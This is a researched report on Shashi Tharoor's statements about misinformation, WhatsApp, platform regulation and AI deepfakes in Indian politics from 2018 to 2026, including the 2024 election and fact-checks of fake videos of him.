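# Shashi Tharoor on AI, deepfakes, misinformation and Indian democracy

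## Tharoor on fake news and platforms before generative AI, 2018 to 2022

Shashi Tharoor is an Indian politician and author who has represented Thiruvananthapuram, the capital of the southern state of Kerala, in parliament since 2009. He belongs to the Indian National Congress, the main rival of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which has governed India under Narendra Modi since 2014. Before entering politics, he worked at the United Nations, where he ran the communications department as an under-secretary-general. He has been a junior minister and writes columns for Project Syndicate, which supplies commentary to newspapers around the world. He was still a Congress MP in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Shashi Tharoor says Congress can undo BJP's delimitation framework* (2026).

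Tharoor was writing about false content in Indian politics by 2018, years before cheap tools could produce a convincing fake video. Misinformation is false content, whatever the spreader's intent, and disinformation is false content made or spread to deceive. A deepfake is video, audio or an image made or altered with AI so that a person appears to say or do something they did not. Deepfakes of Tharoor circulated in 2026, but he first complained about cruder material: forwarded text, old photographs with new captions, and pictures retouched in ordinary software. He blamed much of it on the BJP's IT cell, the party's unit for online campaigning.

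### The 2018 column

Tharoor set out his case in *India's Social-Media Lynch Mobs*, a column that Project Syndicate published on 12 July 2018 and Asia Times reprinted. He began with a case in which senior passport officials transferred a colleague for making bigoted remarks to an interfaith couple applying for a passport. The foreign minister, Sushma Swaraj of the BJP, was abroad at the time, but members and supporters of her own party attacked her on Twitter. They called her "Begum", a Muslim honorific, and urged her husband to beat her. When Swaraj asked her followers in a Twitter poll whether they approved of the abuse, 43% sided with the trolls. Maya Mirchandani, who studies hate speech at the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, dates the row to June 2018 and likewise treats it as a strange turn in India's argument over trolling.

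In Tharoor's view, Swaraj's own party, the BJP, had created the trolls she faced. He wrote that it had spent a decade building an online army, starting in opposition, when it supposedly could not get its views into the mainstream press, and that by 2014 the trolls were part of its campaigns. He took the details from Swati Chaturvedi's 2016 book. *I Am a Troll* describes cells of paid workers in India and abroad, each running several accounts. He added that women were treated worst, and cited a BJP activist's threat to rape the ten-year-old daughter of a Congress spokeswoman, which led to an arrest. Apart from Chaturvedi's book, his evidence for an organised operation was mostly what he had seen as a regular target. He gave no count of accounts or payments.

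He then turned from abuse to falsehood, and said explicitly that the BJP's supporters were not the only offenders. Rumours on WhatsApp had led mobs to kill people wrongly taken for cow slaughterers or child kidnappers. He counted 15 such lynchings in nine states over the previous year, with 27 deaths. He also recalled a panic in which people passed off photographs of cyclone victims in Myanmar as pictures of Muslims butchered in India's northeast. Some Muslim activists threatened revenge, and tens of thousands of northeasterners fled their homes and jobs in other Indian cities. Tharoor did not date the panic, but it happened in 2012, under a Congress-led coalition, so this part of the problem predated Modi's government.

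In the column, Tharoor saw "no easy solution" and feared that a wave of regulation could lead to censorship in other media. He made no specific requests of WhatsApp or the government, and hoped only that the BJP might recognise the problem now that one of its own had suffered from it.

He was more pointed at a public meeting in January 2019, where he called trolling "an organised technique of the ruling party", according to The Indian Express' *Shashi Tharoor* (2019). He listed WhatsApp hoaxes that people had believed, including one that UNESCO had voted Modi the best prime minister in the world, and complained that the public had no system for telling which posts were fake. But he also attacked the government's draft rules on online content. He read them as letting officials order the removal of anything they found offensive, and he urged citizens to send in objections. The drafts led to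 the IT Rules of 2021, which set out what a platform must do to keep its safe harbour (legal protection from liability for what users post). The government extended these rules to AI-generated content in 2026.

### WhatsApp and the 2019 election

In May 2019, during the general election, Tharoor published *India's New Social Media Politics* in Project Syndicate. Qantara ran the same text as *India's WhatsApp elections*. He began by arguing that no Indian election could be won or lost on social media alone. He considered Twitter useless for filling a rally, because it had 30 million active users in a country whose constituencies hold about two million people each. Its influence was mostly indirect, he wrote, through the stories that newspapers and television picked up from it.

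WhatsApp worried him more, because a party could choose who received what. He wrote that a party sorts people into groups by caste, religion, interest or a single cause, then sends each group a stream of messages that reinforce its biases and persuade its members that the party is on their side. Tharoor wrote that the BJP had an estimated half a million groups. He quoted Amit Malviya, the head of the party's IT cell, who had said in March that the coming election could be called "WhatsApp elections". Disinformation was rife in the BJP's groups, Tharoor wrote, including invented accounts of what he and other Congress leaders had said and doctored images that made opposition figures look like traitors.

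Tharoor gave WhatsApp some credit for limiting forwarded messages to five recipients and agreeing to block numbers that the Election Commission, the constitutional body that runs India's elections, identified as sources of fake news. Still, little had been done about the problem. Offenders soon found new numbers, and he thought a government with a stake in the outcome would ignore offences by its own partisans. This explanation leaves out the Election Commission's own duty to police campaign conduct whatever the government wants, since Tharoor mentioned the Commission only as a source of numbers to block.

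The half-million figure deserves some caution. Open Magazine's *The Dark Side of the Boon*, an essay from the same campaign, cites a reported 87,000 WhatsApp groups devoted to swaying voters. At the essay's assumed limit of 256 members per group, 87,000 groups could hold about 22 million people and half a million could hold 128 million. Neither text explains how the groups were counted. Tharoor also feared that many people would vote on the basis of disinformation, but he offered no evidence that false messages had changed votes, and his opening argument gives a reason to doubt that they decided the result.

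The Open essay describes manipulation on both sides. In a case study, Ben Nimmo of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found both pro-BJP and pro-Congress bots trying to manipulate Twitter traffic on 9 and 10 February 2019. They had little effect because the accounts had few followers. The essay also describes a video, sent to its writer, that supposedly showed "BJP goons" beating a Muslim man. The fact-checking site Alt News had traced it to gang violence. Nothing links the video to Congress, but it was false content that hurt the BJP. According to the essay, most parties use some form of automated or data-driven propaganda, and those with more money and staff control more of the flow. Tharoor's column did not mention any such activity on his own side.

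### Did WhatsApp cause the lynchings?

*WhatsApp Vigilantes*, by Banaji and Bhat of the London School of Economics, is the best test of the causal claim in the 2018 column. It draws on research from 2018 and 2019. Their team spoke to about 275 WhatsApp users in Karnataka, Maharashtra, Madhya Pradesh and Uttar Pradesh, through 65 long interviews and 16 focus groups. They also interviewed ten experts in fields such as policing, fact-checking and journalism, and examined more than 1,000 pieces of content that users chose to share with them.

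Banaji and Bhat concluded that people spread the falsehoods behind mob violence mostly out of prejudice and ideology, not because of ignorance or poor technical skills. The users most likely to pass on hateful falsehoods were technologically literate Hindu men of the upper and middle castes. They believed a message because it matched what they already thought of Muslims or Dalits (the castes once treated as untouchable), and they often found the same stereotype on television when they looked for a second source. For rumours about child kidnappers, the researchers instead found a general mistrust of strangers combined with strong trust in whoever had forwarded the warning.

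Tharoor's column had put cow-related lynchings and killings driven by panic about kidnappers in one sentence. Separating them matters for his argument because a party that stirs up hatred of Muslims is obviously responsible for the lynchings over cows, but much less obviously for the panic about kidnappers.

WhatsApp still had a part in both. Banaji and Bhat wrote that in almost every documented case, people used it or a similar service to circulate the accusation, gather the mob and share footage afterwards. But they thought other observers had overestimated the technology's influence and underestimated that of broadcast news, ministers' speeches and local conditions. Madrigal (2018) had argued much the same in *India's Lynching Epidemic and the Problem With Blaming Tech*, published in The Atlantic, saying that old social divisions and failures of government had given people licence to kill.

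On the whole, this supports Tharoor's case against the BJP and weakens any case against the app alone. Banaji and Bhat found that the major parties, "in particular the governing party", had a sophisticated network for spreading messages quickly while keeping deniability. Like Tharoor, they saw that people banned by WhatsApp bought a cheap SIM card and started again. The study is limited because WhatsApp funded it through a research award, local contacts helped to find the participants, and encryption meant that nobody could say how typical the messages were. Although interviews can show why people forward a rumour, they cannot show how many of the 27 people in Tharoor's count would have lived without WhatsApp.

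### The parliamentary IT committee

In September 2019 Tharoor became chair of parliament's standing committee on information technology, a panel of 31 members from both houses (Kerala Kaumudi, 2019). This put him in a position to question the companies. Such committees can call witnesses and publish recommendations, but the government does not have to follow them.

The biggest dispute of his tenure began in August 2020, when The Wall Street Journal reported that Ankhi Das, Facebook's top policy executive in India, had opposed applying the company's hate-speech rules to BJP politicians because doing so could harm its business. Tharoor announced on Twitter that the committee would want to hear from Facebook about the reports and "what they propose to do about hate-speech in India" (JURIST, *A Legal Analysis of Shashi Tharoor's Power to Summon Facebook*, 2020). *Facebook under scrutiny following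 report that it was soft* (Rai, 2020) also covered his plan to question the company. He did not propose a rule of his own for platforms at this point.

BJP members objected to both the accusation and the procedure. Nishikant Dubey, a BJP member of the committee, filed a privilege motion (a complaint that someone has infringed the rights of parliament) against Tharoor and the Congress leader Rahul Gandhi. He argued that accusing the BJP of wrongdoing amounted to accusing all its MPs, according to The Quint's *Facebook Row Intensifies*. NDTV reported that Dubey also asked the Speaker of the lower house to remove Tharoor as chair, arguing that a chair could not summon anyone without consulting the members. The Quint also reported that a BJP colleague, Rajyavardhan Rathore, did not object to summoning Facebook but complained that Tharoor had gone to the media before talking to the committee.

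Tharoor filed a privilege notice of his own against Dubey. Arvind Kurian Abraham, a Delhi lawyer, defended Tharoor's legal position in The Wire. Abraham argued that the committee's approved agenda already included the misuse of social media, and that the rules did not require members to approve each witness on an agreed subject. He added that members who thought a witness irrelevant could say so at the meeting and force a vote. His argument makes Dubey's claim about powers look weak, but it does not address Rathore's point about courtesy. Facebook's India head, Ajit Mohan, appeared before the panel on 2 September, according to Udayavani's *Facebook India chief Ajit Mohan appears before Parliamentary panel* (2020).

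The committee later examined the government's own conduct more often. It recommended a central database of all internet shutdown orders, with the reasons for each and its duration. In July 2021, officials were due to answer claims of snooping at a meeting on the Pegasus spyware, but it did not go ahead because too few members came. Tharoor complained, in The Quint, that some people had turned the committee into "some sort of a ping pong match". When word spread in September 2022 that he would lose the chair, five members asked the Speaker to keep him. One of them, Anil Agrawal, belonged to the BJP, according to South First's *Rare show of solidarity as Tharoor is removed as chairman* (2022). Prataprao Jadhav, from a faction of the regional party Shiv Sena, still replaced him on 4 October 2022, according to The Quint's *Govt Removes Tharoor as IT Panel Chair*.

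### Twitter's "manipulated media" label

From March 2020, without any new law, Twitter enforced a policy against synthetic or manipulated media likely to cause harm. It could attach a warning label to such posts, including those of politicians. The Express Tribune's *In a first for India, Twitter flags BJP leader's tweet* describes the label's first use on an Indian politician, late that year. The tweet was by Malviya, the IT cell head whom Tharoor had quoted in 2019. During farmers' protests, a photograph of a policeman swinging a baton at an elderly farmer had gone viral, and Malviya posted a cropped video to suggest that the man had escaped unhurt. The footage was real, as The Wire pointed out, but the editing made it misleading. "Manipulated media" therefore covers deepfakes and any other image, audio or video that someone edits or fabricates and presents as genuine, with or without AI.

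In 2021 Twitter put the same label on a post by a national spokesperson for the ruling BJP. The Delhi police told the company to remove the label and then went to its offices in the capital, according to a Rest of World report that MediaWell excerpts.

### The police cases of January 2021

Tharoor himself faced an accusation of spreading fake news over the same farmers' protests. On 26 January 2021, India's Republic Day, protesters drove tractors into Delhi and clashed with police, and a young farmer named Navreet Singh died. In early posts, some citing eyewitnesses, journalists said that police had shot him. The police released footage of his tractor overturning at a barricade and said that the crash had killed him.

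Within days, police in four BJP-ruled states (Uttar Pradesh, Madhya Pradesh, Haryana and Karnataka) had opened cases against Tharoor and six senior journalists over their posts (Human Rights Watch, 2021). The Delhi police also opened a case. The first complaint, quoted in The Wire, accused them of coordinating to circulate fake news in order to cause riots. The charges included sedition, promoting enmity between communities and criminal conspiracy. The complainant, a resident of Noida, near Delhi, told a reporter he had not expected a sedition case.

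The facts were in dispute for some time. The Independent's *Indian police accuse top journalists of 'sedition' and inciting violence* said the post-mortem had reportedly ruled out a bullet wound. One of the accused, the television anchor Rajdeep Sardesai, had withdrawn his claim minutes after the police released their video, but his channel still took him off air for two weeks. In The Caravan's *Navreet Singh death*, two eyewitnesses maintained that police had fired, and an expert judged the wounds consistent with a bullet. The police denied it. Nation Next's *Shashi Tharoor calls farmer's death controversy on R-Day 'deeply disturbing'* reported that on 30 January Tharoor shared an article about the family's allegations, called it a "deeply disturbing report" and asked whether it was fake news or forbidden news.

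If the police account is right, the first posts were misinformation, because people repeated a grave claim before anyone had verified it. The complaints alleged disinformation, a planned deception, but the published accounts of them contain little evidence of planning except that several people posted the same claim on the same day. Tharoor had warned in 2018 that regulation could lead to censorship. In this case, a sitting MP faced the threat of arrest by five police forces under existing penal code provisions on sedition and promoting enmity, without any special law on fake news.

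The Supreme Court stayed the arrests on 9 February, as Scroll.in's *Shashi Tharoor, 6 journalists cannot be arrested for tweets on farmer's death* reported. Solicitor General Tushar Mehta, for the Delhi police, offered to show the judges the "horrendous effect" of such posts from people with huge followings. Tharoor had been saying something similar about WhatsApp. The court put off deciding whether the cases should stand.

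## AI and false claims in the 2024 general election

India held its 2024 general election in seven phases between 19 April and 1 June. By then generative AI, software that produces text, sound or images on request, had made it cheap to copy a politician's face or voice. Tharoor, who was seeking a fourth term in Thiruvananthapuram, said little about the technology before the vote. During the campaign he received an official warning for remarks he had made in a television interview, without any use of AI.

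### The replica interview

In February 2024 the Mathrubhumi International Festival of Letters in Thiruvananthapuram had an AI-generated replica of Tharoor interview the real one. Deccan Herald's *When Shashi Tharoor met his AI doppelgänger* describes the conversation. The newspaper disclosed that it had used a generative AI tool to write the item, which its staff then edited, so its paraphrases of Tharoor may not be fully reliable. It is unclear how the organisers made the replica. A blog post, *Shashi Tharoor Interviews Shashi Tharoor* (2024), mentions several generative AI tools without naming them.

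The replica asked Tharoor how generative AI would change language and communication, and why he was so active on social media. He answered the second question with a warning about echo chambers and vested interests that manipulate discussion online. This was a milder version of his 2019 column on the BJP's WhatsApp groups, and in Deccan Herald's paraphrase he did not name a party. Afterwards he shared a link to the conversation and called it "Just amazing!" He found meeting his double fascinating but also disquieting, and worried that people might misuse the technology. In February 2026 someone circulated a fake video of him praising Pakistan (Onmanorama, 2026).

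*India's Experiments With AI in the 2024 Elections* (Gupta and Mathews, 2024) lists the session among the beneficial uses of AI, as a new way of engaging voters. That seems exaggerated, because a literature festival staged the session two months before polling began, and the topics included cricket and student theatre. Nothing in the accounts suggests that his campaign commissioned the replica.

Tharoor made no demands of the platforms, the Election Commission or the government in the reported parts of this conversation, and he does not appear to have made any about deepfakes elsewhere in 2023 or 2024. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, published an open letter urging parties and candidates not to use deepfakes, according to the South China Morning Post's *India's politics becomes an AI arms race as deepfakes threaten elections*. Modi had asked journalists in 2023 to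 educate the public about deepfakes. Tharoor's opponent probably pressed the platforms harder than any other politician did.

### The contest with Rajeev Chandrasekhar

The BJP's candidate in Thiruvananthapuram was Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister for electronics and information technology. At the start of 2024 he said India had "woken up earlier" than other countries to the danger of deepfakes and warned social media companies that the government would hold them accountable for any deepfakes on their platforms, according to the Reuters Institute's *AI deepfakes, bad laws*.

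In February a user asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, whether Modi was a fascist, and it replied that some experts had described his policies that way. Chandrasekhar quickly posted that the answer broke the IT Rules and several provisions of criminal law. In March the government told companies to get its permission before launching "unreliable" or "under-tested" AI models, then withdrew the order two weeks later, as Gupta and Mathews recount. Mitali Mukherjee, who wrote the Reuters Institute article, thought that damaging laws might be a bigger risk to India than the technology. Tharoor had made a similar objection to the draft IT Rules in 2019, but his later court dispute with Chandrasekhar was about a different matter.

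In early April Tharoor gave an interview to the Kerala channel 24 News. He alleged that Chandrasekhar was trying to buy votes in the coastal areas by paying community leaders, according to Kerala Kaumudi's *Allegation against Rajeev Chandrasekhar; Shashi Tharoor gets warning from Election Commission* (2024). The news agency ANI reported that J.R. Padmakumar, the BJP's legal convenor for the election, complained to the district's election officer on 6 April.

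The complaint fell under the Model Code of Conduct, the Election Commission of India's rules for parties and candidates during a campaign. On 1 March the commission had asked parties to avoid "utterances without factual basis aimed at misleading the voters". Tharoor replied that he had named neither Chandrasekhar nor the BJP. Aswathy Sreenivas, the official in charge of the code in the district, rejected this defence and gave him a "strict warning" not to make unverified allegations again, according to Scroll.

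Udayavani quoted the order, dated 12 April, which held that "any reasonable man" could have worked out whom Tharoor meant, that he had offered no proof, and that such a grave allegation was unwarranted and violated the code. The order cleared him of a more serious charge of appealing to caste or religious feeling. The channel also had to stop broadcasting the interview.

Tharoor kept the seat, and Chandrasekhar filed a criminal complaint against him. In September 2024 a Delhi magistrate took up the complaint, which cited defamation and section 171G of the penal code, covering false statements in connection with an election, according to Bar and Bench's *Rouse Avenue Court takes cognisance of defamation complaint by Rajeev Chandrashekhar*. Chandrasekhar argued that Tharoor had known the statements were false and that he had lost the election because of them.

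Another magistrate, Paras Dalal, dismissed the complaint on 4 February 2025. The most detailed account is in National Herald's *Delhi court junks defamation case against Congress MP Shashi Tharoor* (2025), a news agency report carried by a newspaper with links to Congress. Dalal found that Tharoor had not referred to Chandrasekhar or the BJP as bribing voters in any of the three clips before the court. When the channel kept asking about talk of bribes, Tharoor answered that he had heard it too but there was no evidence. He also said it was natural for the BJP to spend two or three times as much as his side, and Dalal took this as a remark about the whole country.

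A day before the dismissal, the Delhi High Court summoned Tharoor in a separate civil suit, in which Chandrasekhar sought 100 million rupees for damage to his reputation. In May 2025 a High Court judge said that Chandrasekhar's challenge to the dismissal "required consideration" and asked Tharoor to respond, according to The Week's *Delhi HC asks for Tharoor's response on Rajeev Chandrasekhar's defamation plea* (2025). The court set the next hearing for 16 September, according to The Mooknayak's *Delhi HC issues notice to Shashi Tharoor on Rajeev Chandrasekhar's defamation plea*.

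The two officials disagreed about what a viewer would have understood. Sreenivas thought a reasonable person could identify the target, whereas Dalal looked for an accusation aimed directly at Chandrasekhar and found none. They also applied different rules. Breaching the code led to a warning in this case, while criminal defamation can carry two years in prison. Neither decided whether anyone had paid for votes, so it's not clear that the allegation was misinformation. But even on Dalal's kinder reading, Tharoor repeated a damaging rumour on television during an election while conceding that nobody could prove it. He had spent years complaining about people who did this on WhatsApp, though viewers of the interview could at least see who was speaking and hear the caveat.

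Dalal added that someone who takes a fragment of an answer and puts it in a new context can present "a complete different picture". The biggest row over a fake video in the 2024 campaign began roughly that way.

### The Amit Shah video and the three-hour deadline

Amit Shah, the home minister and one of the BJP's most powerful figures, gave a speech in the southern state of Telangana about reservations, the quotas in government jobs and universities for disadvantaged groups. According to ANI, he promised to withdraw what he called unconstitutional reservations for Muslims and guarantee the quotas for Dalits, tribal communities and other disadvantaged castes. Someone altered the footage so that he seemed to call for an end to all reservations.

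New Lines Magazine's *AI and Deepfakes Played a Big Role in India's Elections* explains that the Amit Shah video, which the BJP accused Congress of deepfaking, was only an edit of real footage. It was an older kind of manipulated media, like the cropped clip of the farmer that Malviya posted in 2020. Even so, news agency copy in Deccan Herald listed it among recent deepfakes, and so did the OECD's incident database, in *Delhi court grants bail in Amit Shah deepfake video case* (2024). The mistake matters for policy because a rule that covered only AI-generated content would not have applied to this video.

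A cybercrime unit in Shah's ministry filed the complaint that led the Delhi police to open a case, according to Udayavani's *Amit Shah fake video case* (2024). Police in Telangana, which Congress governed, arrested five Congress workers. On 3 May the Delhi police arrested Arun Reddy, who ran the "Spirit of Congress" account on X. Arab News' *India opposition social media chief arrested over doctored video* (2024) described him as the party's social media chief. A Delhi court had granted him bail by 13 May.

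An arrest does not prove that Reddy or the others made the video, but the case differs from the examples in Tharoor's 2018 and 2019 columns, in which the doctored images of politicians came from the BJP's side. It resembles the 2021 police cases against Tharoor.

On 6 May, the Election Commission set a three-hour deadline for removing fake content. A BJP delegation led by Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, had asked it a week earlier for "urgent measures" against deepfakes, according to BOOM's *ECI Cracks Down On Deepfakes, Sets 3-Hour Deadline For Fake Content Removal*. Congress representatives also met the Delhi police commissioner on 6 May to complain about fake and edited videos, according to National Herald's *Remove fake content within 3 hours*.

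The Election Commission of India's *ECI directs responsible and ethical use of social media platforms* (2024) directed parties not to publish or circulate deepfake audio and video, or any information that was "patently false, untrue or misleading". Parties had to take such content down within three hours of learning about it and warn the person responsible in the party. They also had to report unlawful information and fake accounts to the platforms, and take persistent problems to the appeals committee under the IT Rules. The Commission pointed parties to existing laws, including the Information Technology Act, the penal code and the election statutes, but didn't ban AI from campaigns.

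The three hours began when someone told a party about a fake, however long the post had been up. The press note mentions no penalty for missing the deadline, and it leaves each party to discipline its own people. It contains no orders to the platforms, which had only a voluntary code of ethics for elections. Gupta and Mathews concluded that the Commission had largely relied on the companies to regulate themselves. The directions came too late for Tharoor's contest, because Thiruvananthapuram had voted on 26 April.

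### Did AI fakes matter?

Much of the AI content in the campaign was authorised by the politician shown in it or by the party. Parties spent an estimated $50 million on such material, according to New Lines Magazine. Gupta and Mathews treat this figure as a pre-vote projection, so it is a rough guide at best. Dhanuraj, Harilal and Solomon (2024), in *Generative AI and Its Influence on India's 2024 Elections*, put total election spending at $16 billion, which would make the AI share about 0.3%.

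Campaigns could reach many voters on a small budget. More than 50 million AI-generated voice calls were reportedly made in two months, according to DiResta (2026), in *Democracy vs Deepfakes*. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, whose firm makes AI content for politicians, told Dhanuraj and colleagues that less than $60,000 would pay for about half a million personalised calls and messages in a candidate's voice, or roughly 12 cents each. He has an interest in making the service sound cheap, but a BJP member in Rajasthan reportedly paid even less, spending $24,000 on AI calls and video messages to reach 1.2 million people. Voters often didn't know that the voice was synthetic, so even an authorised call could deceive them about who was speaking.

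The best-known fakes were of film stars. One showed Ranveer Singh criticising Modi, whom he had praised in the original video, and another showed Aamir Khan attacking the BJP. Both clips ended with an appeal to vote for Congress, and Dhanuraj and colleagues report that these and similar videos drew more than half a million views. No source shows that Congress made them. The party did openly share an AI parody on Instagram that put Modi's face on a singer performing a song called "Thief", and the BJP replied with an AI video mocking Rahul Gandhi. Both parties used AI mostly for jokes that few viewers would have taken for real footage.

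Researchers and fact-checkers made several attempts to find out how common deceptive AI content was:

| Who counted | What they examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| BOOM, a fact-checking site | 258 fact checks, March to May 2024 | 12 concerned AI-generated images or videos |
| Project Shakti, a fact-checking project backed by Google | Election-related stories it reviewed | 2% concerned deepfakes or other AI content |
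| Researchers in Uttar Pradesh | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages from a study of 500 mobile internet users | 1% contained AI-generated content |

The first row comes from New Lines Magazine and the other two from Gupta and Mathews. BOOM's share, just under 5%, is the highest of the three. Most of the false content was still the cruder kind Tharoor described in 2018.

Indian fact-checkers and media groups set up the Deepfakes Analysis Unit in March 2024, with a WhatsApp number to which anyone could send a suspicious recording. Staff ran each file through several detection tools and, if at least three indicated AI, passed it to outside forensic experts. Raina (2024), who heads the unit, wrote in *Year of elections* that it had reviewed hundreds of audio and video files. It saw relatively few full deepfakes during the election. More often, someone had added a synthetic voice to a video, sometimes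 without using AI to alter the pictures.

Raina's findings are a reason to treat the low percentages with care. AI-generated speech is harder to detect than altered video, especially under music or background noise, so checkers were most likely to miss the most common kind of AI fake. The unit's total is a poor measure of prevalence because it depends on who knew about the contact number and chose to use it.

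The bigger problem with using any of these figures to judge the effect on votes is that they count items, and one item can reach ten people or ten million. Fact-checking sites pick the claims they consider worth checking. Encryption hides most of what people forward on WhatsApp, as Banaji and Bhat had found in their research on the lynchings. Even a perfect record of who saw each fake would not show whether anyone changed their vote, stayed at home or simply enjoyed a message they already agreed with. To measure that, researchers would need to compare similar voters who did and did not see the material. During the campaign, the political scientist Gilles Verniers told the Reuters Institute that social scientists were not yet measuring the real impact of deepfakes on it.

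Dhanuraj and colleagues found "no hard evidence" that the surge of false content around the election had affected voters. They report a consulting firm's survey in which 91% of respondents aged 25 or under in and around Delhi believed that false information could influence voting decisions, but such beliefs are weak evidence that it does.

Gupta and Mathews agreed that the catastrophe some had feared did not happen, and described AI as an amplifier of existing campaign methods. This seems right for 2024. Their explanation for the low counts is less convincing. They suggest that language models were poor at the local languages in which most Indian misinformation spreads, yet campaigns were already using AI to put Modi's speeches into Tamil, Telugu, Bengali and other languages. A simpler explanation is that forgers didn't need AI. An ordinary edit of Shah's speech caused more trouble than almost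 any deepfake. If Gupta and Mathews are right, though, the low counts depended on a weakness of the models of the time and are a poor guide to later elections.

The platforms' defences against fakes were weak. Two campaign groups, Ekō and India Civil Watch International, tested Facebook's parent company, Meta, by submitting political advertisements with AI-manipulated images, some of them abusive towards Muslims or false about political leaders. Meta approved them. Tharoor had wanted to examine the company's handling of hate speech as committee chair in 2020. The test did not measure how many real advertisers tried the same thing, but it showed that a low number of detected fakes was not proof of good screening.

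A count of fakes would miss some of the damage. DiResta points to the liar's dividend, the advantage a public figure gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. In 2023 a BJP politician in Tamil Nadu released two recordings in which a state minister, P. Thiagarajan, seemed to accuse his own party of corruption. Thiagarajan said AI had fabricated them. Independent experts concluded that the first might have been tampered with but the second was authentic, according to the Reuters Institute. During the 2024 campaign a client asked Jadoun to make a convincing deepfake from a genuine, damaging video of the client's own candidate, so that voters would disbelieve the original. Jadoun says he refused.

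## Deepfake videos of Tharoor in 2026

In 2019 Tharoor complained about invented accounts of what he had said. By 2026 deepfake videos were also copying his voice. Most of the known fakes made him seem to praise Pakistan's diplomacy or attack Modi's. Such remarks could do an Indian politician real harm, since India and Pakistan had fought a four-day conflict in May 2025.

### The cricket video

On 1 February 2026 Pakistan announced that its team would not play India on 15 February in the men's T20 cricket World Cup, which India and Sri Lanka were hosting. Tharoor called the politicisation of sport on both sides "pretty disgraceful", NDTV reported. Pakistan dropped the boycott on 9 February. The next day reporters in Delhi questioned Tharoor as he sat in his car. He told them in Hindi that politicians should keep out of cricket and that he was glad the match would go ahead. The news agency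 ANI posted a clip of the exchange.

Within two days, a 24-second version was circulating on X in which he spoke English and said something different. He seemed to call Pakistan's diplomacy "absolute brilliance" and say it had "completely pinned" the Indian cricket board. Alt News found the video in a post by Zahid Gishkori, who describes himself as an investigations editor at the Pakistani channel Hum News. His post drew more than 700,000 views. An account called The Whistle Blower (@InsiderWB) shared the video on 11 February, but that post later disappeared. It is unclear who posted the video first.

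Tharoor reposted Gishkori's video on 12 February and dismissed it as a poor AI fake, saying it was "neither my language nor my voice." His office then urged citizens, media platforms and the authorities to report the video and get it removed promptly, according to Asianet Newsable's *Shashi Tharoor condemns 'fabricated' deepfake video praising Pakistan* (2026). He later took his complaint about deepfakes to the Delhi High Court.

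Fact-checkers easily identified this video as fake. Alt News noticed microphones from three news agencies in the video, but none of those agencies had reported any praise for Pakistan. A reverse image search, which looks online for pictures matching a still from the video, led to ANI's post of 10 February, which showed the same scene with different words. Alphonso (2026), in *India-Pak Match*, a fact check for BOOM, also ran the voice through a detector from the company Hiya, which gave it 2 out of 100 for authenticity. The Quint's *AI-Generated of Shashi Tharoor Praising Pakistan Cricket Board Viral as Real* reported that the voice sounded muffled, as if recorded over the footage.

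Onmanorama based its argument on Tharoor's speaking style, saying that the politician, known for his polished English, would have said "absolutely brilliant". This is weak evidence because a forger with a better script would have avoided this objection.

Fakes about the match targeted Rajeev Shukla, vice-president of the Indian cricket board, as well as Tharoor. The Pakistani channel ARY News broadcast AI-generated audio of Shukla, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Audio Targets BCCI VP Rajeev Shukla on Pakistani TV* (2026).

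### How the forgers worked

The videos of Tharoor all use genuine interviews with the sound replaced by a cloned voice. Voice-cloning software is trained on recordings of a person's speech and can then read out any text in that voice. In most of the clips, the forger also altered the lips and jaw to fit the new words but left the rest of the picture mostly unchanged. The face, clothes, setting and often a news agency's watermark come from the real interview. Nobody has identified the software used.

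The forgers may not have altered Tharoor's lip movements in the February video. Alt News described the real and fake versions as "identical frame to frame", and The Free Press Journal reported that Tharoor pointed to lip movements that did not match the words. Both descriptions would fit an English voice laid over footage of him speaking Hindi. However, Odisha Bytes reported that the forgers had changed the lip movements, among other things.

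People who often speak in public are easier to fake, and Tharoor has been giving interviews for decades. Raina, the head of the Deepfakes Analysis Unit, told BOOM that Indian military officers had become easier targets once they gave more interviews after the 2025 conflict.

### The later fakes

The next fake used footage of Tharoor discussing the American and Israeli war on Iran, which the news agency PTI had posted on 14 March. In the altered version, he appears to call Modi's conduct a "historical blunder" and say that Pakistan was doing better diplomatically. *Deepfakes Of Tharoor, Ex Army Chief Target India's Defence And Diplomacy Strategies* (Das, 2026) shows that @InsiderWB posted it with a caption that copied the opening of PTI's own. The director general of Pakistan's broadcasting regulator, Ayesha Manzoor Wattoo, shared the post. According to the Pakistani fact-checking site Soch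 Fact Check, a Pakistani journalist's copy drew 42,800 views before he deleted it.

The cricket video was circulating again by 31 March, when Tharoor told the public: "If I haven't tweeted it, don't believe it."

On 8 April the United States and Iran agreed to a two-week ceasefire that Pakistan had helped to arrange. @InsiderWB then posted a one-minute video in which Tharoor appeared to call this a "massive strategic failure" by the Indian government. *Video Of Shashi Tharoor Criticising India's US-Iran War Strategy Is Deepfake* (Das, 2026) traced the footage to a December 2025 India Today interview with Rajdeep Sardesai. The forger had added a banner reading "India Loses At Global Stage" and made Tharoor appear to say that he had "never criticised Prime Minister Modi or the BJP before", though he had done so in his columns.

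This video has the best figures for reach. The Express Tribune's *Fact check* counted 161,100 views for the @InsiderWB post, 183,400 for a copy by the Pakistani journalist Kamran Khan and over 10,000 for one by Sharjeel Inam Memon, a senior minister in Sindh province. Other copies had about 59,000 between them. The total is roughly 414,000 views, but one person can account for several, and the figures don't show how many viewers were in India.

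Another April video used ANI footage from 11 April to make Tharoor appear to say that Pakistan had colonised Indian diplomacy as Britain had once colonised India. The Quint found that he had actually been talking about Washington's influence over the wording of a statement by Pakistan's prime minister. The undated *Deepfake Shared to Falsely Claim Shashi Tharoor Praised Pakistan's Diplomacy*, also from The Quint, covers a similar fake made from a talk to the India Thai Chamber of Commerce.

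In early August Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Turkey signed a defence pact in Mecca. By 9 August people were sharing a fake video in which Tharoor calls Indian diplomacy "completely ineffective" by comparison, according to iVerify Pakistan's *Indian Politician Shashi Tharoor's viral video about Makkah agreement is fake*. The footage came from an NDTV interview of 9 April, four months before the pact. Soch Fact Check found that the video had 59,700 views on X.

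A video about the same pact was still circulating in late September, this time appearing to show Tharoor calling it a threat to India. *Fact-checking Shashi Tharoor's Mecca pact threat statement* (Vasudevan, 2026), written for the Malayalam newspaper Mathrubhumi, identified the video as AI-generated.

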